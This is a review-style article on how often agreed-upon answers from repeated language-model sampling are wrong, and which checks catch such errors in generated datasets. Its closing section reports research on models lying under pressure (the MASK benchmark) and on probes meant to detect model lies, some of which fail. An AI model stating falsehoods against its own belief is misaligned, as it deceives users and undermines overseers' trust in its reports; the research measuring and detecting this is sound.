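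Wei and colleagues asked four models every question 100 times at a temperature of 1, grouped identical answers and checked whether the most common one was correct. For all four models, answers that appeared more often were more likely to be right. The best calibrated was o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The share of its samples that gave the most common answer was about equal to the probability that the answer was right. It answered only 43 per cent of the questions correctly with a single attempt, so it was well calibrated despite being inaccurate, like the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

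### Ding's test of GPT-4.1

In 2026, Ding found a much weaker link on harder questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two question sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option science questions from GPQA, and the AIME competition problems have whole-number answers below 1,000. Each student drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 answers across the class.

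Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and correctness, which is 0 if the two are unrelated. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the maximum is below 1, at about 0.87 when half the answers are right. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. All twelve were positive, so agreement carried some information about correctness in every case.

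A dataset builder needs to know how many wrong answers pass the agreement threshold. The table gives the GPQA results for a threshold of 80 per cent.

| Model | Precision with no threshold | Coverage at 80% agreement | Precision at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (three groups of students) | 51–52% | 59–67% | 57–64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written-out reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% |
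| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but the agreement threshold improved its accuracy the least. Its agreed answers were wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the mini model when the prompt asked for written-out reasoning. Choosing the model with the highest average agreement would therefore have produced some of the worst labels.

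On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. The students had written their own prompts, so changes in wording did not remove these errors. Ding also compared agreement with the mini model's stated confidence and with the probability it gave to its own answer being true. On 50 GPQA questions, neither was clearly better than agreement.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and the mini model 48 GPQA questions in the original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 samples each time. A model that chose by content would keep the same majority answer even when its letter changed. The mini model did so on only 35 per cent of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 56 per cent. The mini model's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39. Both chose option D about 15 per cent of the time, whatever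 it contained, instead of the expected 25. With only 48 questions these figures are rough, but they show how 50 samples that all see the options in the same order can agree for a reason unrelated to the subject.

In an exploratory check, Ding asked three Claude models the same 48 questions, with ten samples each. When at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 43 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Opus 4.7. As with GPT-4.1, the largest model gave the most consistent answers but was not the most accurate.

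Models from the two companies also shared errors. When GPT-4.1 and Haiku both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions, about twice as often as expected from their general preferences for certain options. GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet on 10 of 14 such questions and Opus on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance. Agreement between the companies' models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

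The students in Ding's study took the same course and may have exchanged code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the mini model's, with identical accuracy. The study did not cover models trained to reason at length, and Ding treated GPQA's answer key as correct despite the faulty questions mentioned earlier.

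Hand checks suggest that errors in the answer key explain only some of the cases where an agreed answer is marked wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a check of three GPQA questions that found independent support for a wrong key in only one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems, out of 198, that a panel of four models got unanimously wrong, and counts four as real model errors. In one of them, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Even if a third of GPT-4.1's agreed errors were faults in the key, 32 per cent of its agreed answers would still be wrong.

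### When the vote is worse than a single answer

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures the share of questions on which voting "backfires", meaning that a majority vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than one sample. Bahuguna drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at a temperature of 0.7 from two small models without reasoning training. Voting backfired on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

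Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama. This is possible because the gains, though rarer than the losses, are larger. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. A vote over 64 samples is then right only about 3 per cent of the time, a loss of 27 points. On another question, the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time. The vote is then right about 95 per cent of the time, a gain of 55 points, which offsets the loss on about two questions of the first kind.

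A right answer that loses the vote must have less than half of the samples, so voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than 50 points. With four options, a right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

The accuracy of the answers with the highest agreement is more useful for labelling. Among questions with at least 75 per cent agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right on 52.5 per cent and Llama's on 28.6 per cent, barely better than picking an option at random. Llama's figure comes from only 35 questions, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 45 per cent. Bahuguna also used agreement among eight samples to decide which questions needed a full vote, which saved samples but made almost no difference to accuracy. Bahuguna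 could not explain why agreement was such a poor guide.

### More capable models

Stronger models do much better on questions that are easy for them. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests, with five samples each. GPT-5's five answers matched on 92.8 per cent of the questions, and its majority answer was right on 99.0 per cent of all the questions, so at most about 1 per cent of its unanimous answers were wrong. The past tests may have been in GPT-5's training data, but it did nearly as well on a test published after that data ended. When the leading models missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

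*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on professional finance exams and on calculations from company reports. It mostly measured consistency across altered versions of a question, such as a paraphrase or a translation, rather than across repeated samples of the same prompt. A consistency threshold of 0.8 kept 90 per cent of the answers and cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, but 60 per cent of the errors still passed.

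Raising the threshold hardly helped, which Zhang, Gondara and Novikova take as evidence that these errors are stable. Their design partly explains this result. They usually compared only four answers, and a single differing answer lowers the score to 0.59 under their formula, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 effectively requires all four to match.

Models from late 2026 still repeat wrong answers on hard questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions with 4 to 32 options each. The models answered about 56 to 72 per cent correctly. Each model answered every question in eight option orders. Of the answers that stayed the same in all eight, 17.8 to 21.5 per cent were wrong. Most of the models ran with low reasoning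 effort, so more reasoning may produce better labels.

Song and colleagues also repeated the questions eight times with the options in the same order. Shuffling the options made the six models change their answers on only 2 to 7 per cent more of the questions than repetition alone did, so option order seems to matter less for these models than it did for GPT-4.1 mini.

The same study included two versions of Jev, a model built to choose among listed options. Jev repeated its choices more reliably than any of the six general-purpose models when the options stayed in the same order, but only 54 to 55 per cent of its unanimous answers were right.

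None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because reasoning models differ from other models in many ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves the model unchanged. He tested them on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question.

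In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65 to 77 per cent for the smaller model and from 61 to 74 per cent for the larger one. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 37 per cent to 14 per cent. Turning reasoning on should therefore produce fewer wrong labels, but drawing more samples will do less to remove those that remain.

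### Why the rates differ so much

Agreed answers to medical questions can be wrong far more often when the questions are harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines questions on which eight candidate answers all agree. On three medical question sets, 13.4, 17.7 and 22.3 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level set, 79.0 per cent were wrong. Unanimity was also rarer on MedXpertQA, at 29 per cent of questions compared with 55 to 59 per cent on the other sets.

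The studies in the next table define agreement differently, so it shows only how wide the range is.

| Questions | Study | Test of agreement | Agreed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission tests | Ku (GPT-5) | 5 of 5 | About 1% at most |
| Finance exams and reports | Zhang, Gondara and Novikova | Score of at least 0.8 | 6% |
| MedQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 8 of 8 | 13% |
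| Graduate-level and legal questions | Song and colleagues (general-purpose models) | Same in 8 option orders | 18–22% |
| GPQA Diamond | Ding (GPT-4.1) | At least 80% | 48% |
| MedXpertQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 8 of 8 | 79% |

Much of the range comes from how often the models are right before any filtering. The threshold in the finance study was a weak filter, passing about 93 per cent of the right answers but also 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The kept answers were mostly right because the models had answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly before filtering. If the models had been right on 48 per cent, as GPT-4.1 was on GPQA, the same filter would have left about 41 per cent of the kept answers wrong. The share of GPT-4.1's kept answers that were actually wrong on GPQA was not much higher, at 48 per cent.

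How often the agreed answer is right also depends on how much the wrong answers vary. Guesses at an obscure name or date rarely match, but a hard science problem may have one tempting mistake that leads every sample to the same wrong answer. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to be plausible, so the most tempting mistake is often among them. This may be why agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on GPQA for every model that Ding tested, even though the models got fewer AIME problems right.

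However, wrong answers to open-ended questions sometimes agree. In the finance study, errors passed the threshold most often on questions that asked for a calculated number, at about 83 per cent, compared with 48 to 60 per cent on the multiple-choice exams. Calculations that use the same wrong row of a table give the same wrong number.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) used the same set of calculation questions, FinQA, and sampled eight answers to each. Qwen3 8B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, at 70 per cent compared with 60, but its unanimous answers were worse labels because they were wrong more often. All eight of Qwen's answers agreed on 82 per cent of the questions, and about 23 per cent of those agreed answers were wrong. Llama's agreed on 36 per cent, and about 14 per cent of those were wrong.

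Multiple choice has a further problem, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculated how far this limits any score based on a model's own answers. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6 per cent of GPQA questions. If it guessed evenly among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, it knew the answer to (0.386 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 18.1 per cent, of the questions, and 53 per cent of its right answers were lucky guesses. A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could rank lucky guesses above wrong answers no better than chance. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, so part of its poor result is due to the question format.

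### What this means for generated questions

A dataset builder does not know how hard the generated questions are for the model and cannot tell from the agreement rate. Suppose that 90 per cent of answers to easy questions pass the agreement threshold and 1 per cent of those are wrong, while 75 per cent of answers to hard questions pass and half of those are wrong.

| Share of hard questions | Coverage | Wrong labels among those kept |
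|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 5% |
| 30% | 86% | 14% |
| 50% | 83% | 23% |

Coverage falls by only six points from the first row to the last, while the error rate more than quadruples. The three datasets would look very similar to a builder who checked only agreement.

Some builders also deliberately make their questions harder, as in SAND-Math and R-Zero. These measurements may explain why R-Zero's labels became less accurate during training. Error rates from SimpleQA or GPQA can indicate possible problems, but builders have to measure the rate for their own dataset.

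### Measuring the rate for one dataset

A hand audit is the most direct way to measure how often the agreed answer is right. The dataset's builder draws a random sample of the labelled questions, has a person establish the right answers, and counts the wrong labels. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend auditing a small sample before trusting a consistency filter in a new field, and publishing the error rate among the answers the filter keeps.

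It helps to stratify the sample, which means dividing the dataset into groups and drawing from each. Unanimous and barely agreed answers probably have different error rates, and a plain random sample might contain too few of the smaller group. The builder then weights each group's error rate by its share of the dataset:

error rate = Σ wᵢ eᵢ, with a standard error of √(Σ wᵢ² eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/nᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a group's share of the dataset, eᵢ is the share of wrong labels found in it, and nᵢ is the number of questions checked. Suppose a dataset has 4,000 questions with unanimous answers and 2,000 with agreement between 80 and 99 per cent. The builder checks 200 of each and finds 8 wrong labels in the first group and 30 in the second, or 4 and 15 per cent. The weighted error rate is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 15, or 7.7 per cent. The standard error is 1.25 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval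 (1.96 standard errors either side) is 5.2 to 10.1 per cent. The dataset therefore probably contains between 310 and 610 wrong labels. Dividing the 38 errors by the 400 questions checked would give 9.5 per cent, which is too high because the builder checked a larger share of the second group.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind at Amazon. The dataset contains 12,726 generated product descriptions in four languages, each labelled for whether the text supports a particular claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Seven language models, each used with three different prompts, gave 21 votes on every label. If the majority vote matched the original label, the team accepted it without human review. This happened for 89 per cent of the dataset, and an expert decided the rest.

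An annotator then checked 400 of the accepted labels, including 100 on which the judges had been unanimous and 300 on which they had disagreed. The annotator overturned 12, or 3.0 per cent (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7 per cent), all from the 300 on which the judges had disagreed. The annotator was unsure about six more, and counting those as errors would raise the rate to 4.5 per cent. Because disagreements made up three-quarters of the audit but only 59 per cent of the accepted labels, Scarinci and colleagues weighted the results and estimated that 2.4 per cent of the accepted labels were wrong.

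That figure is weak evidence of how often one model's repeated answer is right. The agreement in SynthAVE is between a label generator and a panel of judge models from seven companies, and these models make some different mistakes. The judges were also given the product text, whereas a model that answers a factual question from memory has no source text to check.

A dataset can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. If 3 per cent of the unanimous labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). By the usual rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after an error-free sample is 3 divided by the sample size, or 3 per cent for a sample of 100. A builder who wants to rule out anything above 1 per cent needs an error-free sample of 300. Scarinci and colleagues counted the unanimous labels as having no errors. If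 3 per cent of them were wrong, the error rate of the accepted labels would be 3.6 per cent instead of 2.4.

The auditor can also make mistakes. When a third person answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as not matching the key. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15, and that the third person had misread a source or answered incompletely in another 13. The remaining 28 exposed real faults in the dataset, from which Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3 per cent. A builder should therefore recheck every apparent error before counting it.

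The auditor should work out each answer before seeing the model's, because a confident wrong answer can be persuasive. Finding an award or a date may take a few minutes with a search engine, but a graduate-level chemistry problem may need a chemist. Audits therefore take the most effort on the kind of question where agreed answers are most often wrong.

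## Which false answers pass the agreement test, and what catches them?

By auditing a sample by hand, a dataset builder can estimate how many agreed answers are wrong, but can identify only the wrong answers in that sample. Finding the others requires a check that can detect an error even when the model repeats it. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) reports that the language model LLaDA, asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays, answered "baseball" each time. Noto is a footballer, and more samples would probably have repeated the error.

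### Repeated errors and model size

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which all 16 of a model's answers have the same meaning, and inconsistent errors, in which they do not. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. A large Llama model marked the answers, and a person who reviewed 300 of its marks disagreed with one.

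As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so the agreement test catches a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. Label precision can still improve, because larger models also repeat more right answers. Suppose a small model consistently gives 400 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a larger model gives 700 and 50. Precision rises from 89 to 93 per cent, although each model adds 50 false labels to the dataset.

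The share of a model's errors that count as repeated depends heavily on how answers are matched. Darshan and colleagues drew three answers to each question and called an error repeated if at least two of the three matched. When they compared the words in the answers, 59 to 77 per cent of the errors by LLaDA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were repeated. When they required matching answers to entail each other, 20 to 56 per cent were. Few of the repeated errors seem to be correct answers marked wrong, since an automated recheck of 1,214 from LLaDA found only six that were right.

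Whether a model repeats a wrong answer depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and another model, Dream, both answered the same 347 questions wrongly. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 of them, but Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248. For example, when asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

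### How four kinds of detector fared

Tan and colleagues tested whether four other signals could find the errors that agreement misses: the average probability of the tokens in the answer, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was true, semantic entropy, and a probe trained on the model's activations with known answers. Each detector had to separate right answers from an equal number of errors, either all inconsistent or all self-consistent. The AUROC scores below are averages over four models and both question sets, calculated from the published results.

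| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its weakness on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from its definition. If all the samples of a wrong answer mean the same thing, their entropy is 0, and no right answer can score lower. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it can't exceed 0.5 on these errors, and it drops below 0.5 whenever the samples for some right answers vary in meaning. The full method can depart slightly from this limit because it also uses token probabilities.

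Darshan and colleagues warn that such comparisons are partly circular, because they sort errors by agreement and then test a measure of agreement. In their data, the gap in AUROC between varied and repeated errors was 0.35 to 0.46 when they scored answers by disagreement. When they kept the same sorting but scored whole responses by shared wording or similarity in meaning, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. Repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set.

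This objection applies less to the probe results, because a probe is given only one of the sampled answers. The results suggest that a model's activations differ somewhat between repeated errors and repeated correct answers, although the difference is smaller than for errors that vary.

### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues improved the probe by giving the question and the first model's answer to a second model. They trained another probe on the second model's activations and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for those trained on the same one. This requires no further sampling because the second model only reads the answer once.

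Adding even a small second model improved the probe's score. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, the probe scored 0.825 alone, 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the 7B model's activations.

Training these probes requires questions with known answers, which a newly generated dataset lacks. Self-consistency labels can't replace known answers, because they mark every self-consistent error as true and would teach the probe to do the same. A builder could train the probe on a published question set and apply it to the generated questions. The score of 0.83 on an unfamiliar set suggests that this would help, but both of Tan and colleagues' sets consist of human-written questions, so the result may not carry over to generated ones.

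### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

Researchers rarely establish why a model repeats a particular error, and Tan and colleagues leave the causes to future work. Some causes are easy to recognise, though, and they need different checks.

The most familiar false answers that pass the agreement test are common misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 open models on TruthfulQA's questions about such claims. Most of the wrong answers stayed the same when the order of the worked examples in the prompt changed.

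Outdated statements in training data can have the same effect even if nobody believes them any more. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022, so a model trained largely on text from those years may answer "Nur-Sultan" every time. Answer keys can go out of date too. TriviaQA's key lists Chicago as the place the Oscar statuettes come from, which was true until a foundry in New York State took over in 2016.

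A model with no information may also fall back on an association. It might link a Japanese name with baseball, a popular sport in Japan, which would explain the answer about Noto. Darshan and colleagues mention defaulting to popular answers as a possible cause but have not demonstrated it.

A prompt's wording can cause errors that the model would otherwise avoid. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?" and it said no three times, giving the factors as 7 and 13 twice and as 7 and 19 once. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly said yes. Samples for one question normally all use the same wording, so they can all contain an error caused by that wording.

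The text around a question can also lead a model to answer it wrongly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six under a plain prompt. When they put a short introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, the models got some of the questions wrong. In 10 to 40 per cent of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

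The two introductions Simhi and colleagues tried tended to produce confident errors on the same questions, so these errors were not random noise. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for random selections of its errors. The researchers mostly measured certainty from token probabilities, so their figures do not show how many of the errors would have been unanimous. But of the three safeguards they compared, repeated sampling let the most errors through.

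Dataset builders should therefore keep roles, stories and stylistic instructions out of the prompt they sample from. PINOSE chooses among five prompts at random, which gives some protection because an error that depends on one prompt will not appear in every answer.

### Questions about things that do not exist

False premises matter more for generated questions than for those in a published quiz, because the model that writes a question can also invent its subject. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which two particles are involved in the Peterson interaction?" The intended answer is a neutrino and a neutron. Physics has no Peterson interaction, so no answer can be true, but a model may well choose one and repeat it.

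Zhou and colleagues had 13 GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama models write 8,840 four-option questions about invented concepts in 17 college subjects. The models wrote half of the questions directly, and wrote the other half after first writing a textbook paragraph about the concept to base the question on. The models then answered one another's questions and their own, with the options shuffled and the paragraph hidden.

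| Who answered | Question written directly | Question written from an invented paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| The researchers, guessing on a sample of 340 | 35% | 55% |
| Models, on average | 54% | 86% |

The models' figures cover only the questions they answered. Some models often refused to answer, but refusals were rarer when the questions were based on an invented paragraph. Claude 3 Opus answered 44 per cent of the questions written directly and 87 per cent of those based on a paragraph.

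Part of the explanation is that the intended answer was often the longest option. This was true of more than half of the questions from most of the models that wrote from a paragraph. Always choosing the longest option would still score below 86 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that similar training data also leads the models to extend familiar patterns in similar ways. Several older models, trained before ChatGPT on much less text, did little better than chance.

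The experiment measured whether models agreed with the question's writer. Each model answered only once, at a temperature of 0, so the experiment did not measure whether a model would repeat its own answer. It also used deliberately invented concepts, so it does not show how often such concepts appear in an ordinary generated dataset. It does show that a second model may give the intended answer even when the concept is invented, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a question's subject exists.

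The models were more likely to spot a fictional concept when asked directly whether a paragraph described a real one than when a fifth answer option said that the concept did not exist. A dataset builder can therefore check each question's premise in a separate step before sampling answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### Rewording the question

If an error depends on the wording, asking the question in several ways should expose it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write ten rewordings of each question, remove any that changed the meaning, and answer each of the rest once. They compared whole question-answer pairs, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The table gives the AUROC for detecting false answers. The last column uses answers from a second model, Guanaco 33B. The researchers did not report its results for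 the first two sets in this test.

| Question set | Ten samples, one wording | Ten rewordings | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because every number in the first set was prime. A model that said yes to every reworded question would have scored 1. The senator set has the same problem, since the right answer to every question was no. The gains of about 0.07 on the two open-ended sets better show what rewording can do.

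Rewording also reduces coverage. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer under a quarter of the possible wordings of a question and the right answer under the rest. A builder who samples from one random wording will label the wrong answer true 25 per cent of the time. If the builder uses five random wordings and requires all the answers to match, the wrong answer passes 0.1 per cent of the time, but the right answer passes only 24 per cent of the time instead of 75.

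Ganesh and colleagues measured how often small changes to a prompt alter the answer. When they shuffled the answer options for the medical questions in Med-HALT, five of the largest models from six families changed their answers to at least half of the questions, although their overall accuracy barely changed. When they shuffled the worked examples in the TruthfulQA prompts, the same models changed their answers to only 17 to 23 per cent of the questions. The two results are not strictly comparable, because shuffling examples may be a milder change than shuffling options.

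The contrast still fits what one would expect from the two kinds of error. Rewording a question can expose a guess or an error caused by the phrasing, but a model that has learned a misconception will usually repeat it however the question is worded. Similarly, GPT-4.1 made some of its GPQA errors under every prompt that Ding's students wrote.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts, and found that more consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make these mistakes, so the result is more useful for choosing a model than for filtering its answers.

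### Asking a second model

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that wrong answer too in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Suppose 800 right and 200 wrong answers pass the agreement test, and the dataset builder keeps only those that a second model also gives consistently. If the second model confirms 80 per cent of the right answers and 9.6 per cent of the wrong ones, 640 right and about 19 wrong answers remain, and precision rises from 80 to 97 per cent.

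Other pairs of models may share far more errors, as GPT-4.1 and the Claude models did on GPQA. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5 14B, so it probably answered many of those questions correctly. Two models of similar ability, trained on similar text, would be a harder test.

The second model also has to be able to answer questions on the subject correctly. On Zhang and colleagues' senator questions, Guanaco and a smaller model, Falcon 7B, refused to answer so often that they detected false answers poorly. On Natural Questions, Guanaco's answers were less useful than GPT-3.5's own answers to the reworded questions.

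Xue and colleagues save money by consulting the second model only when the first model's agreement is intermediate. Their method accepts answers with high agreement and rejects those with low agreement without consulting it. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, they kept 95 per cent of the possible improvement in AUROC while cutting the cost of consulting it by 13.5 to 28 per cent.

This rule suits a general error detector but not a labeller, because self-consistent errors have high agreement and the rule accepts them unchecked. A builder who already drops questions with low or middling agreement should use the whole checking budget on the high-agreement answers. If checking them all costs too much, the builder can send a random share to the second model and use the disagreements to find the subjects where errors are concentrated.

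### Checking against the web

A web search can catch errors that every available model shares, because the evidence comes from outside the models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in other models' responses. It labelled each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information, and the researchers treated the last two as false.

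A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The search found 80.6 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unaltered details.

The value of such a check depends on how many of the agreed answers are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 are wrong, a check with these rates removes about 161 wrong answers and 126 right ones, raising the share of correct answers from 80 to about 95 per cent. If only 20 are wrong, it removes 16 wrong answers and 155 right ones. About nine in ten flagged answers are then correct, so a person should review them before the builder discards any.

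Obeso and colleagues then trained probes on the web-checked labels, so that later checks would need no search. On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe, which also makes small changes to the model's weights, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A simple probe that leaves the model unchanged scored 0.87. The test also used the web-checked labels as its answer key, so the probes may have scored higher partly because they learned the labeller's tendencies.

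Generated datasets usually contain short answers, and the probes' advantage over semantic entropy varied on these. On TriviaQA, the best probe scored 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.81 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the simple probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91. These scores combine repeated and varied errors, so they do not measure how well the probes detect the errors that pass an agreement test.

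Searching also fails to catch some false answers. A search for a popular misconception may return pages that repeat it. Because Obeso and colleagues focus on names and dates, their method can miss false connections between real names. Search results also depend on how a question is worded. When Ganesh and colleagues let models consult Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but different wordings of a question often retrieved different documents, and some errors that had been stable began to vary.

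A web search that finds nothing about a question's subject is evidence that the subject is invented. Zhou and colleagues searched Google for the concepts in their questions, and more than 90 per cent of the searches returned nothing relevant. Dropping every question whose subject doesn't appear on the web would remove most inventions of this kind, along with some real but obscure subjects.

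## Does agreement show what is true or what the model believes?

Researchers who build lie detectors need to know what a model believes, because they cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake with an answer key alone. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie in *The MASK Benchmark* as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is made to get the listener to accept it. The table applies this definition to a model asked about the capital of Australia, first neutrally and then under pressure.

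| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the second answer true? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | No, an honest mistake |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Yes |

Checking the answers against an answer key would flag the first two rows but miss the third. To label all three correctly, a researcher has to find out what the model believes, usually by asking it a neutral question several times.

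### How repeated answers become a belief

Ren and colleagues built 1,500 test cases around propositions with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. In each case, a human-written prompt gives the model a motive to say something false. To find the model's belief, they ask it about the same proposition three times without that motive. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and do not count a false statement as a lie.

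The extra questions make the test much stricter. A model guessing at random between yes and no would give three matching answers 25 per cent of the time, but five consistent answers only 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers' main ranking covered ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27 per cent. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its answers matched their lie labels 84 per cent of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

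The scoring may explain part of that decline in honesty. A model gets credit whenever it does not lie, even if it has no consistent belief, and larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Suppose two models each lie about exactly half of the propositions they hold beliefs on. If one holds beliefs on 60 per cent of the propositions and the other on 90 per cent, their honesty scores are 70 and 55 per cent, although they lie at the same rate when they hold a belief.

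Von Klinski and colleagues used five neutral samples to determine the models' default beliefs and kept 1,486 questions on which those beliefs matched the ground truth. They then tested whether probes could recognise a false answer that a model gave while playing one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician.

Most of the existing probes had AUROC scores between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer came from the ordinary assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, several scores fell sharply. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. A new probe, whose training data included instructions to answer wrongly, stayed at 0.98.

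Dropping the questions that the models got wrong left only questions where the truth and the models' default belief match, so a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects belief would get the same score. Only questions that a model consistently gets wrong could show which of the two a probe detects.

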